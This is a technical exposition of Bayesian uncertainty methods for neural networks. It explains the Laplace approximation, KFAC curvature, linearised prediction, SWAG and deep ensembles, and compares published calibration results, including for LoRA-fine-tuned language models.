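The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the peak that MAP training has found. Let $U(w) = L(w) - \log p(w)$ be the MAP objective and $\hat w$ its minimum. The slope at $\hat w$ is zero, so the first term to survive in an expansion is the curvature:

$$U(w) \approx U(\hat w) + \tfrac12 (w - \hat w)^\top H\, (w - \hat w).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ at $\hat w$. The posterior is proportional to $\exp(-U(w))$, so this approximation makes it a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. In the one-weight regression, the mean is 1.6 and the second derivative is 5, so the variance is 0.2. ELBO training gave the same Gaussian, which is the exact posterior.

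The two methods differ when the objective is not quadratic, because Laplace uses the curvature at one point and ELBO training uses the curvature averaged over $q$. Suppose the data loss is $w^4$ and the prior variance is 1. The loss has no curvature at its minimum, so Laplace returns the prior variance of 1. The Gaussian that maximizes the ELBO has a variance of 0.25, and the exact posterior has a variance of 0.28.

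Like MAP training, the Laplace approximation depends on the parameterisation. In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani notes that this can make the approximation unstable. For the earlier prior $w \sim N(0,1)$, the approximation is exact in $w$, but in the coordinate $u = e^w$ it gives a Gaussian with mean 0.37 and standard deviation 0.37. This Gaussian puts 16 per cent of its probability on negative values, although $u$ is always positive.

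The Gaussian comes with an estimate of the evidence, which MAP training alone cannot supply. For one weight whose total loss has curvature $h$, the negative log evidence is approximately

$$L(\hat w) + \frac{\hat w^2}{2\tau^2} + \tfrac12 \log(1 + h\tau^2).$$

The last term is never negative, so shrinking the weight and the prior together no longer lowers the objective without limit. Users can therefore choose the prior variance without validation data. But if they change it after training, $\hat w$ is no longer the posterior peak under the new prior. Early stopping and AdamW's decoupled decay also leave the weights away from the peak, so the derivation omits a gradient term that isn't zero.

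### Storing the curvature

The exact Hessian is too large to store for most networks, and it can have negative curvature in some directions, which would mean a negative variance. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) reviews the usual remedies. The Gauss–Newton approximation avoids negative curvature, as it did for VOGN. Three common simplifications reduce the storage needed.

A diagonal approximation keeps only one curvature per weight, so it has the same flaw as a mean-field Gaussian. In the earlier example with nine observations of the sum of two weights, both nearly double the variance of the sum, while the full Laplace covariance is exact.

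Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) keeps correlations between weights in the same layer. For one layer, let $A_{ik}$ be the average product of inputs $i$ and $k$, and let $G_{jl}$ be the average product of the loss gradients at outputs $j$ and $l$. KFAC approximates the average curvature between the weight from $i$ to $j$ and the weight from $k$ to $l$ as $A_{ik}G_{jl}$, which assumes that inputs and gradients are independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries and takes four terabytes to store. The two KFAC matrices have two million entries in total and take eight megabytes.

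The third option is to treat only the last layer as uncertain and leave the other weights at their MAP values. Daxberger and colleagues recommend this as the default, using KFAC. In their tests on image classifiers, diagonal approximations did much worse than KFAC, and applying Laplace to all layers of a trained network usually did worse than applying it to the last one, because the predictions underfitted. Arbel and colleagues credit MacKay with the first extensive study of Laplace for neural networks, in 1992, and Ritter and colleagues with first using KFAC for it, in 2018.

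### Predicting with a linearised network

That underfitting occurs because the Gauss–Newton approximation treats the network as linear in its weights, but the weights drawn from the Gaussian are used in the original, nonlinear network. Suppose a network computes $w_1 w_2 x$, each weight has prior variance 1, and plenty of data show that the output at $x = 1$ is 1. The MAP weights are then close to (1, 1). Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the Gauss–Newton curvature from the data is zero in that direction and Laplace gives it the full prior variance. A draw one standard deviation in that direction has weights 1.71 and 0.29, whose product is 0.5. The prediction averaged over all draws is also about 0.5 instead of 1.

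Linearised prediction removes the mismatch by using the linear network for predictions too:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; \hat w) + J(x)(w - \hat w),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The outputs then have a Gaussian distribution with mean $f(x; \hat w)$ and covariance $J(x)H^{-1}J(x)^\top$. In the example the average prediction returns to 1.

For a classifier these outputs are logits, and a further approximation turns them into probabilities. With two classes, if the difference between the logits has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the probability is close to the logistic function of $\mu/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$. A mean difference of 3 gives 95 per cent confidence when $v = 0$ and 79 per cent when $v = 10$. Dividing by the square root resembles temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input.

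The derivatives take a lot of compute and memory when the network has many outputs. A language model with two million adapter weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would need 256 billion derivatives for one next-token prediction, which take up about a terabyte. A multiple-choice question with four options needs only eight million. Last-layer Laplace avoids this problem because the outputs are already linear in the last layer's weights, so the derivatives are just that layer's inputs.

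### SWAG and deep ensembles

SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) continues stochastic gradient descent after ordinary training, saves the weights at intervals, and fits a Gaussian to them. The mean is the average of the saved weights. Their scatter gives the covariance, which includes a variance for each weight and some correlations between weights.

The width of this distribution depends on the optimiser's settings as well as the data. In the earlier example, with 99 data points and an average loss of $\tfrac12 w^2$, the posterior variance is 0.01 whatever the learning rate. If the gradients from single examples have a variance of 1 and each batch has ten examples, the weight eventually fluctuates with a variance of 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.1, and 0.011 at a learning rate of 0.2.

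A deep ensemble is simpler. The user trains several ordinary MAP networks, typically five to ten, from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities.

| Method | Training beyond one MAP run | Numbers stored, for $d$ weights | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | One pass through the data | $d$, plus two small matrices | About one forward pass |
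| All-layer Laplace, KFAC | One pass through the data | $d$, plus two matrices per layer | One forward pass and the derivatives of every output |
| SWAG, 20 saved networks | Further passes of gradient descent | About $22d$ | One forward pass per draw |
| Ensemble of $M$ networks | $M - 1$ full runs | $Md$ | $M$ forward passes |

Daxberger and colleagues measured training and prediction times on image classifiers. Last-layer Laplace added almost nothing to either. Deep ensembles and mean-field ELBO training took two to five times as long as MAP. SWAG nearly doubled the training time, partly because each drawn network needs new batch-normalisation statistics. With 30 draws, its predictions took more than ten times as long as MAP's.

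Laplace made networks trained on CIFAR-10 less confident in general but not much better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. On unfamiliar images, it lowered average confidence from 76.1 per cent under MAP to 69.0 per cent, but AUROC, which measures how well the two kinds of image are separated, rose only from 92.1 to 92.2 per cent. The ensemble lowered confidence to 65.4 per cent and raised AUROC to 94.0 per cent.

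Last-layer Laplace can still perform very well on ordinary test images for the computation it needs. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark by Fadel and colleagues, it had an NLL of 0.406, against 0.407 for VIKING and 0.445 for SWAG. The benchmark's MAP networks had an NLL of 0.536 and an accuracy of 82.4 per cent. But the Laplace network's accuracy was 89.4 per cent, the same as the stronger MAP baseline in *Bayes without Underfitting*. That baseline had an NLL of 0.422, so much of the apparent gain over MAP probably came from better ordinary training.

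### What one optimum leaves out

Laplace, SWAG and a mean-field Gaussian all approximate the posterior around a single optimum. Leaving out the other peaks doesn't affect predictions if they correspond to the same network with its hidden units relabelled. Suppose instead that two solutions fit the training data equally well, but for a new image one gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05. A narrow Gaussian around the first solution gives a probability close to 0.95. If each training run is equally likely to find either solution, an ensemble of five networks contains both with probability 15/16, and averaging their predictions then gives a less confident result.

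An ensemble weights each solution by how often training finds it, which may differ from its posterior probability. In the earlier example with a sharp and a flat minimum, the flat one has about 84 per cent of the probability under the Laplace approximation. An ensemble would give the two minima equal weight if half its members reached each one.

It is less clear how much the missing peaks matter in practice. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions on CIFAR-10 with those from the long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs of Izmailov and colleagues. SWAG and an early version of IVON each came closer to those runs than a deep ensemble did, while Laplace barely improved on MAP. Ensembles of IVON networks came closest. The shape of the distribution around one optimum therefore mattered at least as much as the number of optima, although critics have pointed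 out that the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains disagree with one another.

Sampling the whole posterior is feasible on a very small network. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compares methods on networks with about 700 weights. Sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than last-layer Laplace, mean-field ELBO training and an ensemble of ten networks.

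#### Shifted data and fine-tuning

Seligmann and colleagues also tested the methods on six large datasets from the WILDS collection, in which the test data come from new places, times or people. Examples are photographs from new camera traps and product reviews by new reviewers.

With convolutional image networks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than any method built around a single optimum. This held even when all members started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting values of their last layers. Giving each member its own distribution, as in an ensemble of SWAG networks, improved the results only slightly more.

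Ensembles of DistilBERT, a small language model, brought no benefit on either text dataset. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members started so close together that they converged to the same optimum. Both text tasks used the same architecture, so ensembles may still help some other transformers. On these tasks, Bayes by Backprop applied to the last layers was the most accurate method, and SWAG was the best calibrated.

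#### Ensembles for predicting atomic energies

A more recent comparison favours ensembles for networks trained from scratch. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (2025, revised June 2026), Farris, Artrith and colleagues trained networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. They used 7,815 titanium dioxide structures and QM7, a dataset of 7,165 small organic molecules.

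The ensemble had five members. One variational network used a mean-field Gaussian with local reparameterisation, and the other used a "radial" distribution, which draws a random direction for the weights and then a single random distance. Both variational networks averaged 20 draws to predict energies. The table gives three measures, all of which are better when lower: the root-mean-square energy error in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, the NLL, and a calibration error that compares the coverage of predicted intervals with their stated level.

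| Data | Measure | Ensemble | Mean-field | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all | Energy error | 9 | 39 | 38 |
| | NLL | −4.2 | −2.9 | −2.2 |
| | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Titanium dioxide, 20 per cent | Energy error | 291 | 259 | 466 |
| | NLL | −3.3 | −0.5 | 58 |
| | Calibration error | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| QM7 | Energy error | 15.2 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| | NLL | −4.3 | −1.7 | 1.5 |
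| | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The ensemble had the best NLL in every comparison, but the variational networks did better on other measures in a few cases. The radial network was better calibrated on titanium dioxide, the mean-field network had a lower root-mean-square energy error with little data, and both had lower root-mean-square energy errors on QM7. With little data, both also had lower root-mean-square force errors, 1.65 and 1.43 against the ensemble's 2.64. The ensemble's higher root-mean-square errors come from a few large mistakes, which squaring magnifies. It had the lowest mean absolute error for energies and forces in every comparison.

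Calibration error alone can miss predictions that are badly wrong but have very small predicted uncertainties. The radial network's intervals had nearly the right coverage overall, but its NLL was 58 because it made some predictions of this kind. An error of ten predicted standard deviations adds 50 nats to an example's NLL.

On the full titanium dioxide data, training took 1.3 hours for the whole ensemble, 1.2 for the mean-field network and 0.9 for the radial one. Predictions for the test set took 0.03 seconds with the ensemble and 0.64 to 0.71 with the variational networks. Using 20 draws instead of five members explains only a factor of four, so the software and the way it computes forces probably account for much of the gap.

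The variational networks may have been capable of better results. For the mean-field network on the full data, the search over settings selected a posterior scale of 0.00002, a prior scale of 0.39 and a learning rate of 0.00003. If the posterior scale is a starting value, the variances may hardly have changed during training, a problem Unlu and Aitchison warned about.

### Fine-tuned language models

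LoRA makes the Laplace approximation practical for large language models because only the small correction matrices need a distribution. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that training took 1.12 times as long as plain LoRA with Laplace on the whole adapter, 1.05 times as long with Laplace on the last layer alone, and 4.19 times as long with Bayes by Backprop.

In 2025, Cong and colleagues compared three approaches on Llama-3.2-3B, using six datasets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The first applied Laplace to adapters trained with AdamW. The second, BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop), trains on the ELBO but gives a mean-field Gaussian to only one of the two matrices in each correction. The third was IVON. The table shows averages over the six datasets and five training runs, with accuracy and ECE in per cent.

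| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| AdamW, then diagonal Laplace | 76.4 | 19.9 | 0.69 |
| AdamW, then KFAC Laplace | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean prediction | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean prediction | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, 10 draws | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON was the most accurate ELBO method. KFAC Laplace, which is applied after training, was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than IVON but was better calibrated and had a lower NLL. BLoB with averaging had the best calibration and NLL but was less accurate than AdamW.

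Cong and colleagues also pruned the adapters trained with IVON, but not those from the other methods. After training, they set to zero the 10 per cent of weights with the largest posterior variance in each adapter matrix. They report that this clearly improved calibration and sometimes accuracy. AdamW gives no variances to prune by, but Laplace does, and they did not test pruning with Laplace.

IVON's large effective data size, $\lambda$, may have limited its calibration. It was 500,000 or a million, at least 100 times the number of training questions in every dataset and nearly 800 times the number in the smallest. Such a large $\lambda$ makes $q$ very narrow. IVON's calibration error was highest on the smallest dataset, at 19.1 per cent, and lowest on the largest, at 1.2 per cent. But AdamW's calibration was also worst on the smallest dataset, so these results cannot separate the effect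 of $\lambda$ from the effect of having little data.

The diagonal Laplace result shows that too wide a distribution can hurt calibration. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the method had an accuracy of 80.5 per cent and an ECE of 34.5 per cent. Overconfidence can contribute no more than the error rate, 19.5 per cent, so at least 15 points of the ECE must come from underconfidence. Predictions that are too cautious on familiar questions can still look well calibrated on hard ones. On the college-level questions that Cong and colleagues used to test distribution shift, diagonal Laplace had the lowest ECE of all, 8.4 per cent against 11.9 for KFAC Laplace and 12.0 for IVON.

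#### A comparison with temperature scaling

Cong and colleagues did not include temperature scaling. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) included it and added ensembles of ten adapters and Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB). TFB adds noise to a trained adapter and uses a binary search to find the largest noise level that keeps the NLL on the training data within 0.3 per cent of its original value. The table gives the paper's NLL results for Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model, with ECE percentages in brackets.

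| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.829 (8.4) | 1.973 (20.0) | 0.637 (10.5) |
| With temperature scaling | 0.303 (2.7) | 0.658 (6.4) | 0.506 (4.2) |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.591 (6.8) | 1.423 (14.7) | 0.616 (10.0) |
| TFB | 0.499 (5.9) | 1.232 (14.5) | 0.535 (4.7) |
| KFAC Laplace | 0.395 (15.9) | 0.737 (18.3) | 0.516 (4.9) |
| BLoB | 0.252 (2.3) | 0.634 (7.2) | 0.506 (4.6) |

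Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, did better than the ensemble, TFB and Laplace on all three datasets, and came close to BLoB. It needed a validation set, which the other methods did not use. Temperature scaling might also have improved the ensemble a lot, since its members were all overconfident.

Samplawski and colleagues argue that these datasets are poor tests because the model knows most of the answers before fine-tuning. On WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions, the Bayesian methods beat plain fine-tuning when the training set was small, but the differences nearly vanished as it grew from 160 to 10,234 examples. When they used each model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a better NLL than the point estimates, including those with temperature scaling. They suspect Laplace failed to do so because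 a few dozen examples are too few to estimate the curvature well. Laplace also needed far more memory at prediction time than the other methods.

### Fitting only the variances, and warm starts

The ELBO can also be used after MAP training to fit only the variances, keeping the means fixed. Fadel and colleagues tried this with VIKING, which has just two variances to fit. Because the means are fixed, the directions that leave the training losses unchanged are fixed too, so one set of projected random vectors can be reused throughout the fit. This worked well for a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST, but training the means on the ELBO too gave a better network.

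A compromise is to begin with maximum likelihood and then switch to the ELBO. In the same setting, a short maximum-likelihood warm-up helped ELBO training start quickly, but ELBO training could get stuck if the first stage ran to full convergence. Fadel and colleagues suggest that some of the minima reached this way are sharp, so networks drawn from $q$ perform very differently from the network at the centre of $q$, and the gradients become hard to use.

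The curvature expansion from the first section suggests another reason. Near the bottom of a valley with constant curvature, the expected loss added by spread does not depend on the mean, so the average gradient does not move the mean towards a flatter region. The variance adjusts much more easily. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, a $q$ that starts at the sharp minimum can shrink its variance to 0.0099 and stay there, although the flat minimum has a higher ELBO. If maximum likelihood training stops early, the network may not yet have settled into such a valley.
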